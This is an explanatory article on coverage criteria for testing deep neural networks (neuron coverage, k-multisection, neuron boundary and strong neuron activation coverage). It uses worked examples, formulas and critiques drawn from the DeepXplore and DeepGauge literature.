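# Fine-grained coverage criteria for testing deep neural networks: k-multisection, neuron boundary and strong neuron activation coverage

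## Neural network testing and the first neuron coverage measure

K-multisection neuron coverage, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage measure how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a deep neural network. Each is a percentage computed from the values of the network's internal units during the tests. *DeepGauge* (2018), by Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, introduced them as a finer alternative to neuron coverage, which Pei, Cao and colleagues had published in *DeepXplore* (2017).

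The reasoning behind all four measures comes from ordinary software testing, where tests that reach more of a system should find more of its faults. Researchers still dispute whether this applies to neural networks. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers published since neuron coverage appeared, and they connect a dip in publications in 2021 with growing doubt about the criteria's reliability.

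### Neurons, layers and errors

A neuron is the basic computing unit of a network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation value for those inputs. The most common activation function in the networks discussed here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1. Inputs of 6 and 1 give 3 − 1 = 2, and ReLU outputs 2. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 = −2, and ReLU outputs 0, so the neuron has no effect on later neurons for those inputs.

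Neurons are arranged in an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer, and each layer feeds the next. In a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, the early layers tend to respond to edges and colours and the later ones to something like noses or wheels, although Pei and colleagues warn that one cannot always match a neuron to an object. The network learns these responses through training, which adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples, so programmers don't specify them by hand.

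In image networks, a convolutional layer slides a small filter across the picture and produces a grid of values called a feature map. Coverage tools usually average the grid to a single number and count the map as one neuron. Counted this way, LeNet-1, a small network for reading handwritten digits, has only 52 neurons, while ResNet-50, a large classifier of general photographs, has 94,059.

A test suite is the set of inputs that a tester runs through the network, and an error is a wrong output on one of them. *DeepXplore* gives the example of a self-driving network of Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, which correctly steered left when given a picture of a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darkened. Steering right is the error. The defect is whatever in the trained weights produced that error, so a tester can't trace it to a line of code.

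### Coverage in ordinary programs

Coverage criteria turn thoroughness into a count. The tester lists the things that the tests ought to reach, called test objectives, and computes the share that at least one test does reach. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) puts this in a general form that fits nearly everything below: for a set of objectives R and a test suite T,

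coverage = (number of objectives in R that some test in T covers) / (number of objectives in R).

The objectives are the program's statements for statement coverage and the outcomes of each condition for branch coverage. If a program's only conditional is "if speed is above 30, brake", a single test at speed 40 executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is 50%, because the test never makes the condition false.

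Ma and colleagues explain why the coverage percentage matters. A coverage criterion divides the possible inputs into regions according to what the program does with them, and a fixed number of tests is more likely to find different defects when spread over many regions than when concentrated in one. Pei and colleagues give the extreme case of a bug that appears only when the input equals one particular hexadecimal value. Random tests will almost never trigger it, but a coverage report will show which lines no test has run. Some industries require a specific percentage. The European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, for example, requires 100% statement coverage for software at two levels of criticality. Even full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, since a line that ran properly with one value can fail with another.

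These criteria are nearly useless for neural networks. The program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and the same lines execute whatever the input. Pei and colleagues measured this on fifteen networks, for tasks from digit recognition to malware detection. Ten randomly chosen test inputs executed 100% of the lines of Python code in every case, and for most of the networks a single input was enough. The difference between a good network and a bad one lies in the weights, which the program handles as data.

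### The case against relying on accuracy

The usual way to test a network was, and largely still is, to hold back part of the labelled data from training and report the share of it that the network gets right. Pei and colleagues objected that labelling takes a lot of work, since even a security professional may have to run a suspicious program in a sandbox to find out whether it is malicious. They also objected that a random split draws the test data from the same pool as the training data, so inputs that are rare in training are also rare in testing. In their example, if a clown's red nose makes the face-or-car network output "car", ordinary testing will probably never reveal the error, because hardly any picture in the pool has a red nose.

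Ma and colleagues similarly argued that tests may be unrepresentative, since a high score may reflect an easy test set and a network that withstands the known attacks may fail under a new one. They also called it superficial to judge a network by its outputs alone. This last argument is weaker than the others because it assumes that the network's internal activity carries information about errors that the outputs do not, which is what anyone proposing a coverage criterion has to show.

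Coverage depends only on activation values, so a tester can compute it on unlabelled inputs. But it does not show whether an output is correct. Finding errors still requires labels or a substitute for them. In place of labels, *DeepXplore* used disagreement between several networks trained for the same task.

### How neuron coverage works

Pei and colleagues treated the neuron as the counterpart of the program statement. They used the following version of their procedure to compare neuron coverage with code coverage.

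1. Feed one test input through the network and record the activation value of every neuron.
2. Within each layer, rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1. If min and max are the lowest and highest values in the layer for this input, a value v becomes (v − min) / (max − min).
3. Compare every rescaled value with one threshold t, the same for the whole network. A neuron above t counts as activated.
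4. Repeat for the rest of the test suite, and divide the number of neurons that were above t at least once by the total number of neurons.

As a formula, with N the set of neurons and out(n, x) the (rescaled) value of neuron n on input x:

neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" instead of "for at least one x". This must be a slip, because in the surrounding text and the experiments a neuron counts as covered once any input activates it. In the paper's toy example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%.

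The rescaling is easiest to follow on a made-up layer of four neurons, A to D, with a threshold of 0.75.

| Input | Activation values (A, B, C, D) | Rescaled values | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 5, 10 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | D |
| 2 | 0, 4, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 0.25, 0.5 | B |
| 3 | 0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0.25, 0.5 | B |

The first input covers neuron D, the second adds B, and the third adds none, so the final coverage is two neurons out of four, or 50%.

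On the fifteen real networks, the ten random inputs that had executed every line of code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons at this threshold, so the measure leaves room for a test suite to improve. Pei and colleagues also checked that coverage depends on what the inputs show. In LeNet-5, a digit network with 268 neurons, a single image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 activated neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. More varied inputs therefore tend to raise coverage, but this experiment does not support the further conclusion that the errors are in the neurons still uncovered.

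The room for increasing neuron coverage also varies a good deal between networks. The full set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that recognize digits. For the networks that detect malicious PDF files, the full test set reached 100%, so a better test suite could not score higher.

### DeepGauge's objections

Ma and colleagues raised two objections to the definition itself. One is that it applies a single threshold to all neurons, even though their values are distributed very differently. Some neurons stay close to a high average whatever the input, while others have a low average and swing widely around it. For example, no threshold suits both a neuron whose rescaled value always lies between 0.80 and 0.85 and one whose value stays between 0 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.75, every test covers the first neuron and none covers the second.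 Lowering the threshold to 0.05 makes the second neuron informative, but a great many others then count as covered almost at once.

The other objection is to the rescaling. Since the minimum and maximum change with every input, so does the raw value a neuron needs to exceed the 0.75 threshold. In the table above, neuron C reached 5 on the first input and did not count, while neuron B reached only 0.4 on the third input and did, because everything else in the layer was lower. The second and third inputs differ by a factor of ten in how strongly the layer responds, but they are identical after rescaling. In a fully connected layer (one where every neuron takes input from the whole layer before it), the highest neuron is always rescaled to exactly 1, however weak its response.

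The second objection seems to me harder to answer, since no choice of threshold recovers the lost magnitudes. Ma and colleagues supported both objections with measurements in which neuron coverage hardly changed when they added adversarial examples to a test suite.

### Adversarial examples as stand-ins for errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda which, after a change too small for a person to notice, a classifier labels as a gibbon. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where one of the networks under attack misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Ma and colleagues used four methods of making such inputs:

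- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works out for each pixel whether raising or lowering it increases the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and shifts all pixels in that direction at once by the same small amount ε.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and clips the result so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value.
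- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) finds the pixels to which the output is most sensitive and changes those until the network outputs a class chosen in advance.
- The Carlini/Wagner attack (CW), from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), sets up an optimisation problem that trades the size of the change against its success in producing a wrong output.

Adversarial attacks are useful for research on coverage because they can supply many errors to study. A LeNet-5 with 98.96% accuracy makes only about a hundred errors on 10,000 test images. An attack starts from an image with a known label and changes it so little that the label still holds, so nobody has to inspect the result to know that the new output is wrong. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that FGSM is suited to producing examples in bulk because it needs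 only one backward pass per image.

Adversarial attacks make tiny, calculated changes, and a darkened road or a clown's nose may disturb a network differently. Pei and colleagues point out that small variations on one bad image can yield any number of further bad images with the same root cause, so a large number of errors does not imply a large number of defects. A criterion that rises when adversarial examples are added to the test suite is therefore sensitive to that kind of input, but its behaviour on naturally occurring errors remains to be tested.

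### The proposal in DeepGauge

Ma and colleagues replace the common threshold with a separate activation range for each neuron. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation values. The interval between the two is the neuron's normal range (which they call the "major function region"), and the values below and above it form its two corner-case regions. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each normal range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) gives the share of corner-case regions reached, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) gives the share of neurons that some test pushes above their normal range. Because the ranges come from the training data and stay fixed across test inputs, these measures distinguish weak activations from strong ones. *DeepGauge*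 also contains criteria for the most active neurons in each layer, but the three range-based measures are its direct alternatives to neuron coverage.

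## How each neuron's normal range is recorded

Ma and colleagues obtain each neuron's normal range by running a trained network on a profiling set, usually its training data.

1. Run every input in the profiling set through the network, leaving the weights as they are.
2. Read off each neuron's activation value for each input.
3. For each neuron, store the lowest value, the highest value and the standard deviation (σ, a measure of how far the values typically lie from their average).

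In symbols, with φ(x, n) for the activation value of neuron n on input x and P for the profiling set:

low(n) = the smallest φ(x, n) over all x in P

high(n) = the largest φ(x, n) over all x in P

normal range of n = [low(n), high(n)]

These values are not rescaled. The range does not use the standard deviation, which Ma and colleagues use for stricter variants of the corner-case criteria. In those variants, a value must lie half a standard deviation or one full standard deviation beyond the bound to count.

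The researchers profiled three digit-recognition networks on all 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and measured coverage on its 10,000 test images. Retraining a network changes its weights and therefore its activation values, so it needs to be profiled again.

### A layer of three neurons

In a made-up example, a layer has neurons a, b and c, and the profiling set has only five inputs, p1 to p5. Neurons a and c behave like ReLU neurons, which never output less than zero, and b behaves like a neuron without ReLU.

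| Profiling input | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0 | −2 | 0.1 |
| p2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| p3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| p4 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| p5 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| **Normal range** | [0, 10] | [−2, 2] | [0, 0.5] |
| **σ** | 3.58 | 1.41 | 0.17 |

Four test inputs then give the layer these values:

| Test input | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| x2 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 0.45 |
| x3 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
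| x4 | 12.0 | −2.4 | 0.03 |

A value is high or low only relative to its own neuron's range. For c, 0.45 is close to the highest value in profiling, while for a it would be near the bottom. All the values for x1, x2 and x3 lie inside the normal ranges. On x4, neuron a goes above its range and b goes below, while c stays inside. *DeepGauge* places a network in its major function region only if every neuron is inside its range, so on x4 this layer is in the corner-case region even though c is inside its range.

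### Why DeepGauge keeps only two bounds

The ranges are based on the idea that training largely determines how often a neuron takes each value. Ideally, a tester would record that whole distribution and treat the frequent values as the neuron's main function and the rare ones as corner cases. Ma and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation for a network of practical size, so they used the lowest and highest values as an approximation.

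Storing only each neuron's minimum and maximum takes far less space than storing its output for every training image. VGG-19, one of the two photograph classifiers in *DeepGauge*, has 16,168 neurons and was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with more than 1.4 million training images by the paper's count. Storing one value per neuron and image would take about 22.6 billion numbers, while the bounds take 32,336. The bounds can also be computed without keeping earlier outputs. Huawei's *Model-Test Coverage Metrics* (2019), a published implementation of the *DeepGauge* criteria, reads the training images in batches (32 at a time by default) and replaces a neuron's stored minimum or maximum whenever a batch produces a value beyond it.

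Storage and computing time alone don't rule out a more detailed record than the lower and upper bounds. A histogram with a hundred bars per neuron would need about 1.6 million counts for VGG-19. It would also need a second pass over the training images, because the position of the bars depends on the bounds.

The two bounds don't record where the values are dense. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) plotted the values of one randomly chosen neuron of ResNet-50, a photograph classifier, over all its training images, and most of them lay close to zero. Much of such a neuron's normal range may contain very few training values. Yuan and colleagues therefore define corner cases by low density. In their illustration, a group of outliers falls in a sparse area between the two extremes, and neither NBC nor SNAC counts it. Their objection seems right as far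 as the definition goes, since the "major function region" was supposed to hold the frequent values but holds everything between the two most extreme ones.

### What counts as a neuron

What counts as a neuron is obvious in a fully connected layer but not in a convolutional layer, which produces a grid of values per filter. *DeepGauge* reports 52, 148 and 268 neurons for LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, without a breakdown. The breakdown below is reconstructed from the usual layer sizes of these networks. It counts one neuron per feature map and includes the pooling layers, which shrink each map by summarising small blocks of it.

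| Network | Convolutional maps | Pooling maps | Fully connected neurons | Separate softmax outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 52 |
| LeNet-4 | 22 | 22 | 94 | 10 | 148 |
| LeNet-5 | 22 | 22 | 214 | 10 | 268 |
| VGG-19 | 5,504 | 1,472 | 9,192 | 0 | 16,168 |

The *Convolutional Neural Networks (LeNet)* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning lists the layers of LeNet-5 as 6 maps, 6 pooled maps, 16 maps, 16 pooled maps, and fully connected layers of 120, 84 and 10, which add up to 258. A separate softmax layer, which turns the ten output scores into probabilities, adds another ten, for a total of 268. In VGG-19, the convolutional layers have 2 × 64 + 2 × 128 + 4 × 256 + 8 × 512 = 5,504 maps, the five pooling layers have 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 + 512 = 1,472, and the fully connected layers have 4,096 + 4,096 + 1,000 = 9,192 neurons, for a total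 of 16,168. Counting every position of every map would give far larger totals, since the first convolutional layer of VGG-19 alone has 64 maps of 224 × 224 positions, or about 3.2 million values.

Every neuron has the same weight in the coverage percentage, so the rule for what counts as a neuron determines which layers affect the percentage most. In VGG-19, 57% of the neurons are in the last three layers. In LeNet-1, 20 of the 52 neurons are the ten outputs, counted once before softmax and once after. A pooled map also tends to rise and fall with the map it summarises, so counting both repeats much of the same information.

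Other tools and papers count differently:

- The usage example in Huawei's code builds a LeNet-5 and tracks only its convolutional and fully connected layers, which gives 236 neurons for the network that has 268 in *DeepGauge*.
- Yuan and colleagues list 27,560 neurons for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which is exactly its convolutional maps plus its 1,000 outputs. The *DeepGauge* figure of 94,059 fits a count that also takes in the normalisation, activation, addition and pooling layers. On the paper's companion website Ma and colleagues give 94,056 and one layer fewer, a gap that would fit a padding layer with three colour channels.
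- Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, report 532,490 neurons for ResNet56, a much smaller network for 32 × 32 pictures. This matches a count of every position in every convolutional map, plus ten outputs. One neuron per map would give 2,042.

Recurrent networks read a sequence step by step with the same weights, so their neurons can be counted either once or once per step. Ma and colleagues suggest unrolling the network, which means treating the steps as successive layers. Yuan and colleagues do this for a text classifier and report 32,769 neurons in 129 layers, which is consistent with counting 256 neurons at each of 128 steps, plus one output. Coverage percentages from two papers are therefore comparable only if both count neurons the same way, even when the network has the same name.

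### What averaging a feature map hides

The totals in *DeepGauge* are consistent with one value per map, but they don't indicate how each map's grid of values was reduced to one. Huawei's code averages each map over its height and width, then finds the minimum and maximum of those averages across images. The normal range of a convolutional neuron is therefore a range of averages, so the value at a single position in the map can go far beyond that range while the average stays within it.

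In the textbook's LeNet-5, each map of the first layer has 28 × 28 = 784 positions. If one position has the value 78.4 and all the others are zero, the average is 0.1. The average is also 0.1 if every position has the value 0.1, so it does not distinguish one very strong match from a faint response everywhere. It also does not depend on where in the picture the match is.

Averaging dilutes a local change more when the map is larger. If a small mark on the picture raises a patch of 3 × 3 positions by 10 each, the average rises by 90/784, or about 0.11, in this LeNet-5 layer. In the first layer of VGG-19, the same change raises the average by 90/50,176, or less than 0.002. The neuron's range determines whether the rise is enough to reach a new section or cross a bound, but a response unlike anything in the training data can easily go undetected.

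Treating each map as one neuron is still reasonable, because every position in the map uses the same filter weights. Testing an edge in the top left corner separately from an edge in the bottom right would multiply the count without adding new learned behaviour. Taking the highest value in the map instead of the average would preserve isolated peaks but lose how widely the filter responded. Transformer language models raise a similar problem, because each neuron has a value for every token (a word or piece of a word) and a tool may average over them.

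### How far the bounds depend on the profiling data

The bounds are the lowest and highest values in a sample, not limits on what the neuron can output, and a single training input can set either one. In the three-neuron layer, p4 alone sets the upper bound of neuron a at 10. Without p4, the range would be [0, 2], and the neuron's value of 9.0 on x3 would lie far outside it. With p4, 9.0 counts as normal, and to cover the whole range a test suite must also produce values between 2 and 10, although no other training input took the neuron above 2. One blank or badly cropped image among 60,000 could widen a real neuron's range in the same way.

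A wrong label affects the bounds only indirectly, by changing the weights that produce the activation values during training. Profiling doesn't use labels, so mislabelling an image has no direct effect on the bounds of a network that is already trained. Profiling also includes training images that the network misclassifies. A value inside the normal range therefore lies between the lowest and highest values recorded on the training data, but the network may still have misclassified the input that produced it.

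Ma and colleagues acknowledge the quality of the training data as a threat to the validity of their results. To address it, they chose well-known public networks with good training data, but they did not measure how much the ranges change when the data is worse. A tool won't necessarily detect unsuitable data either. Huawei's code accepts any array of images as the training set, and its usage example passes in 32 images of random noise. This demonstrates the function call, but a tester who copied it would get ranges unrelated to the network's training.

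The size of the profiling set matters even if every image in it is good. Adding an input can only widen a range or leave it alone, so a smaller set drawn from the same data gives ranges that are narrower or equal. A short calculation shows how much this can affect the results. Suppose that n profiling images and m test images come from the same source, and that no two of them give a neuron exactly the same value. The highest of the n + m values is then equally likely to belong to any of the images, so the chance that it belongs to a test image, and that the tests push the neuron above its normal range, is

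m / (n + m).

With 60,000 profiling images and 10,000 test images, this is 14.3%, so about one neuron in seven should exceed its upper bound on ordinary test images. On the original MNIST test set, 13.5% of the neurons in LeNet-4 and 14.9% in LeNet-5 did, which is about what chance alone would predict. *DeepGauge* describes such values as rare for inputs that resemble the training data. They are rare for one image and one neuron (1 in 60,001 on the same assumptions), but each neuron has 10,000 chances to exceed its bound over the whole test set.

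LeNet-1 doesn't fit the calculation, with 38.5%, or 20 of its 52 neurons. The network is small and many of its neurons rise and fall together, so a few unusual images can change the percentage a lot. Some real difference between the training and test images may also contribute. The calculation also fails for the lower bounds of many ReLU neurons, because many inputs produce the same minimum output, zero.

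With 6,000 profiling images and the same 10,000 tests, the expected share of neurons that exceed their upper bound rises to 62.5%. With 1,000 profiling images, it is 90.9%. A tester who profiles on a small sample to save time can therefore expect high SNAC from ordinary inputs alone.

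## K-multisection coverage of the normal range

To compute k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), Ma and colleagues count the sections in which at least one test input produces a value. With N the set of neurons, T the test suite and k the number of equal sections per normal range:

KMNC(T, k) = (number of sections that T reaches, summed over all neurons in N) / (k × |N|)

Because every neuron has the same number of sections, the result is also the average of the neurons' individual coverages.

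### The computation

Profiling supplies the bounds low(n) and high(n). Each section has width τ = (high(n) − low(n)) / k, in the notation of *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025). The rest of the calculation takes six steps.

1. Create k flags for each neuron, all switched off.
2. Run one test input through the network and read off each neuron's activation value v.
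3. If v lies below low(n) or above high(n), skip this neuron for this input.
4. Otherwise compute the section index i = floor((v − low(n)) / τ) + 1, where floor means rounding down to a whole number. If v equals high(n), the formula gives k + 1, so use k instead.
5. Switch on flag i, or leave it on if an earlier test has already reached that section.
6. After the last test, count the flags that are on and divide by k × |N|.

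In the previous section's three-neuron layer, k = 5 gives section widths of 2 for neuron a, 0.8 for b and 0.1 for c. On x1, neuron b outputs 0.3. Its range starts at −2, so (0.3 + 2) / 0.8 = 2.875, which rounds down to 2 and puts the value in section 3.

| Test input | Section of a | Section of b | Section of c | New sections | KMNC so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3/15 = 20% |
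| x2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5/15 = 33.3% |
| x3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 8/15 = 53.3% |
| x4 | none | none | 1 | 1 | 9/15 = 60% |

The suite reaches two sections of a, three of b and four of c, or nine out of fifteen. The last input counts only toward the coverage of c, because it takes a and b outside their ranges.

Whether a small difference in output adds coverage depends on where the section edges fall. Neuron a outputs 1.0 on x1 and 1.5 on x2, a difference of 5% of its range, and both values fall in section 1. Neuron b outputs 0.3 on x1 and 0.5 on x3, also a difference of 5% of its range, but an edge at 0.4 separates the two values, so the suite covers another section.

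*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* uses a stricter version, in which a neuron counts as covered only if the tests reach all of its sections. The example scores 0% under this version.

### Edges, outliers and neurons that never vary

Ma and colleagues define the sections as equal parts of a closed range but do not specify which section contains the edge between two neighbours. If both did, a single value could cover two sections. The index formula avoids this by assigning each inner edge to the upper section. For example, neuron a outputs exactly 2 on profiling input p2, which falls in section 2. The choice rarely matters in a real network because few values land exactly on an inner edge. ReLU neurons repeat zero more than any other value, but zero is usually the bottom of the range and belongs to section 1 under either rule.

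A programmer who caps the index at k to handle v = high(n) must first exclude values above the range, or they will all count as covering the last section. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a paper on stress tests for neurostimulation models, ignores out-of-range values in KMNC, but in a related measure it puts out-of-range output values in the highest or lowest bin. For a suite containing only x1 and x4, coverage is 4/15 if out-of-range values are ignored and 6/15 if they are put in the end bins.

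Some neurons output the same value on the whole profiling set, typically zero. Their range has no width, so the index formula divides by zero. The definition in *DeepGauge* makes no provision for this case, and the programmer has to choose one. Suppose the example had a fourth neuron, d, that was always zero in profiling and in the tests:

- Leaving d out of the count keeps KMNC at 9/15, or 60%.
- Keeping its five sections in the total but never marking them as reached gives 9/20, or 45%.
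- Treating all five as reached gives 14/20, or 70%.

Leaving such neurons out seems most sensible, since their sections don't distinguish one test from another. The tester then has to report how many neurons were left out, because the percentage no longer describes the whole network.

### Memory and time

The computation stores two bounds and k flags per neuron, so memory grows in proportion to (2 + k) × |N| (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Antidote or Placebo*). VGG-19 has 16,168 neurons, so with k = 10,000 it needs about 162 million flags, or 20 megabytes at one bit each. ResNet-50 has 94,059 neurons by Ma and colleagues' count, so it needs about 941 million flags at the same k.

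Ren and colleagues give one term for profiling time, proportional to the number of training inputs times the number of neurons, and another for testing time, proportional to |T| × k × |N|. The factor k applies to a program that checks each value against every section in turn. The index formula removes this factor because it finds the section with one division. For 5,000 photographs and VGG-19, this takes about 81 million index calculations instead of 808 billion checks. Running the network takes additional time, which is the same for every criterion.

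The speed of the calculation also depends heavily on how it is coded. Yuan and colleagues found that the published code for the existing criteria mostly used loops, and that computing coverage took over 80% of the time in tests guided by these criteria. Rewriting the calculation as matrix operations made it more than 100 times faster.

### How suite size limits coverage

A test gives each neuron one value, which falls in at most one section. A single test that keeps every neuron inside its range therefore covers exactly |N| of the k × |N| sections, so its KMNC is 1/k whatever the input is. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, point out that almost all single tests therefore have the same KMNC, because very few leave the range. In the example, x1, x2 and x3 each score 20% alone, while x4, the most unusual of the four inputs, scores 6.7%. A single test's score is thus useless for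 choosing between tests, although tests can still differ in how much coverage they add to an existing suite.

It also follows that |T| tests reach at most |T| sections of any neuron:

KMNC(T, k) ≤ |T| / k, whenever |T| is smaller than k.

Ma and colleagues tested VGG-19 and ResNet-50 with 5,000 photographs. In one configuration they set k to 10,000, so the original test set could cover at most 50% of the sections.

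Actual coverage stays well below this limit, because tests land in sections that earlier tests have already reached. How far below is easy to calculate if a neuron's values are spread evenly over its range and the tests are independent. One test then misses a given section with probability 1 − 1/k, and all |T| tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^|T|. The expected share of sections reached is

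1 − (1 − 1/k)^|T|.

With k = 10,000, the expected coverage is 39.3% for 5,000 tests, 63.2% for 10,000 and 86.5% for 20,000. The formula holds for the whole network even if its neurons' outputs are correlated, because correlation doesn't change the average. Covering all 10,000 sections of just one neuron would take about 98,000 such tests on average.

A bigger suite therefore scores higher even if its tests are no better. A difference in KMNC can indicate a difference in quality only if the two suites are the same size. This also applies when comparing a test set with the same set plus extra inputs.

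### Why real values reach fewer sections

*DeepGauge* reports lower coverage than an even spread would give. At k = 10,000, the original test images covered 37.2% of the sections in LeNet-5, compared with an expected 63.2%, and 13.5% in VGG-19, compared with 39.3%.

The main reason is that real activation values cluster. If p_i is the probability that one test lands in section i, the expected coverage of a neuron is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^|T| over its k sections, which is highest when all the probabilities are equal. Shifting probability to a section that already has a high probability adds almost nothing, since some test would have reached it anyway, and it makes the sections that lose probability much more likely to stay empty.

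Suppose that 90% of a neuron's values fall in one tenth of its sections, and that values are spread evenly within that tenth and within the rest. With 10,000 tests and k = 10,000, the tests reach practically all of the 1,000 crowded sections but only about 10.5% of the other 9,000. Expected coverage is 19.5%, compared with 63.2% when values are spread evenly across all sections. Repeated zeros also lower coverage. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero for half the inputs, those inputs all land in section 1, and coverage is only about 39% even if the other values are spread evenly.

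At k = 1,000, 10,000 evenly spread values would reach 99.995% of the sections. LeNet-5 reached only 68.5%, so nearly all of the gap must come from how its values are distributed rather than from the size of the test suite.

### Choosing k

The four test inputs of the worked example give very different percentages as k changes.

| k | Sections reached | Sections in total | KMNC | Limit from suite size |
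|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 9 | 15 | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 9 | 30 | 30% | 40% |
| 20 | 10 | 60 | 16.7% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.33% | 0.4% |

At k = 1 or 2, KMNC is already at its maximum. From k = 20 on, each of the ten distinct values inside a normal range falls in its own section, so a larger k only lowers the score by adding empty sections. KMNC then only counts distinct values, and the count would be the same if they were all clustered in one part of the range.

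Published choices of k range from 10 to 10,000. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 and 10,000 and left the best setting to future work. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives 2,000 as an example, Yuan and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000, and Ren and colleagues chose 10, 50 and 100 for language models. Ren and colleagues measured the coverage of 5,000 texts on the language model Llama-2 and found 98.9% at k = 10, 92.3% at k = 50 and 87.5% at k = 100. At k = 10, additional tests can raise coverage by at most 1.1 percentage points. At k = 100, one section in eight stays empty even though there are on average 50 texts per section, which is again a sign of clustering.

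The choice of k can also reverse the ranking of two test suites. Yuan and colleagues measured how much coverage different suites added beyond the training data's in a network that classifies film reviews. One suite was the real test set of 17,500 reviews. The other was the same size but was made by repeatedly shuffling the words of 100 reviews.

| Suite | Added KMNC at k = 10 | At k = 100 | At k = 1,000 |
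|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 7.68% | 1.92% | 0.05% |
| Shuffled copies of 100 reviews | 3.69% | 2.99% | 0.08% |

At k = 10, the real reviews add about twice as much coverage as the shuffled ones, but they add less than the shuffled ones at the two finer settings. A plausible explanation is that when sections are narrow, the small changes that shuffling causes are enough to move a neuron's output into a new section. At k = 10,000, for example, a neuron with a range of 10 has sections only 0.001 wide.

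Yuan and colleagues treat the real test set as the more diverse suite, which would make the finer settings wrong. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute this kind of ground truth in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Discussing a parallel experiment with noisy copies of images, they argue that such copies may well be new and varied inputs for the network. Even if they are right, a tester who reports KMNC at a single k can't know whether another setting would have reversed the result.

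The expected-coverage formula gives a rough upper limit for k. If k is no more than a tenth of the number of tests, an even spread would reach more than 99.99% of the sections, so any shortfall reflects the distribution of the values, not the size of the suite. For 10,000 tests, k can be as high as 1,000, the lower of the two settings in *DeepGauge*, but for the 5,000 photographs it can be no higher than 500. Coverage saturates if k is too small, and the tester has to try several values to find the lower limit.

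### Equal weight for rare and common values

Every section counts equally in KMNC, whether it contains half the training values or none. In the worked example with k = 5, even the five profiling inputs reach only 12 of the 15 sections, or 80%. Full coverage may require values that no input can produce. Kim and colleagues note that ordinary programs also have test goals that no test can satisfy, so 100% coverage is not a practical target for those programs either.

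Because all sections have equal weight, a clustered neuron's KMNC score also depends mostly on rare values within the normal range. In the neuron above, nine tenths of the sections share one tenth of the values. Any reasonable test suite covers the crowded sections, so suites differ in how many of the sparse ones they reach.

Giving a rarely reached section the same weight as a common one isn't necessarily a flaw. Branch coverage treats branches the same way, and testers want it to, because bugs can survive for a long time in code that seldom runs. The comparison is limited, though, because each branch has its own code, which can contain its own mistake, while the network processes values in neighbouring sections of a neuron's range with the same weights. Experiments would have to show whether reaching a second section makes a tester more likely to find an error.

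Yuan and colleagues argue that dividing a neuron's continuous output into discrete sections loses information. They propose a measure based on the variance of the output values, which needs no k. Kim and colleagues accept this criticism of sections but show that adding tests can lower the variance. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

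KMNC is monotonic, meaning that adding tests never lowers it, because a flag stays on once it is set. It also doesn't depend on the order in which the tests run, and it has a known maximum. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure with the first two properties may be possible, such as one based on volume, but they expect it to be harder to compute and to lack an intuitive reading as a percentage.

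## Coverage of values outside the normal range

KMNC ignores every value outside a neuron's normal range. Ma and colleagues cover those values with two further criteria, which use the same bounds from profiling. Each neuron n has a lower corner-case region, below low(n), and an upper one, above high(n). A value exactly on a bound is still normal. A test suite T covers a region if at least one test puts the neuron's value in it. If T covers the upper regions of U neurons and the lower regions of L neurons, then

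NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = U / |N|

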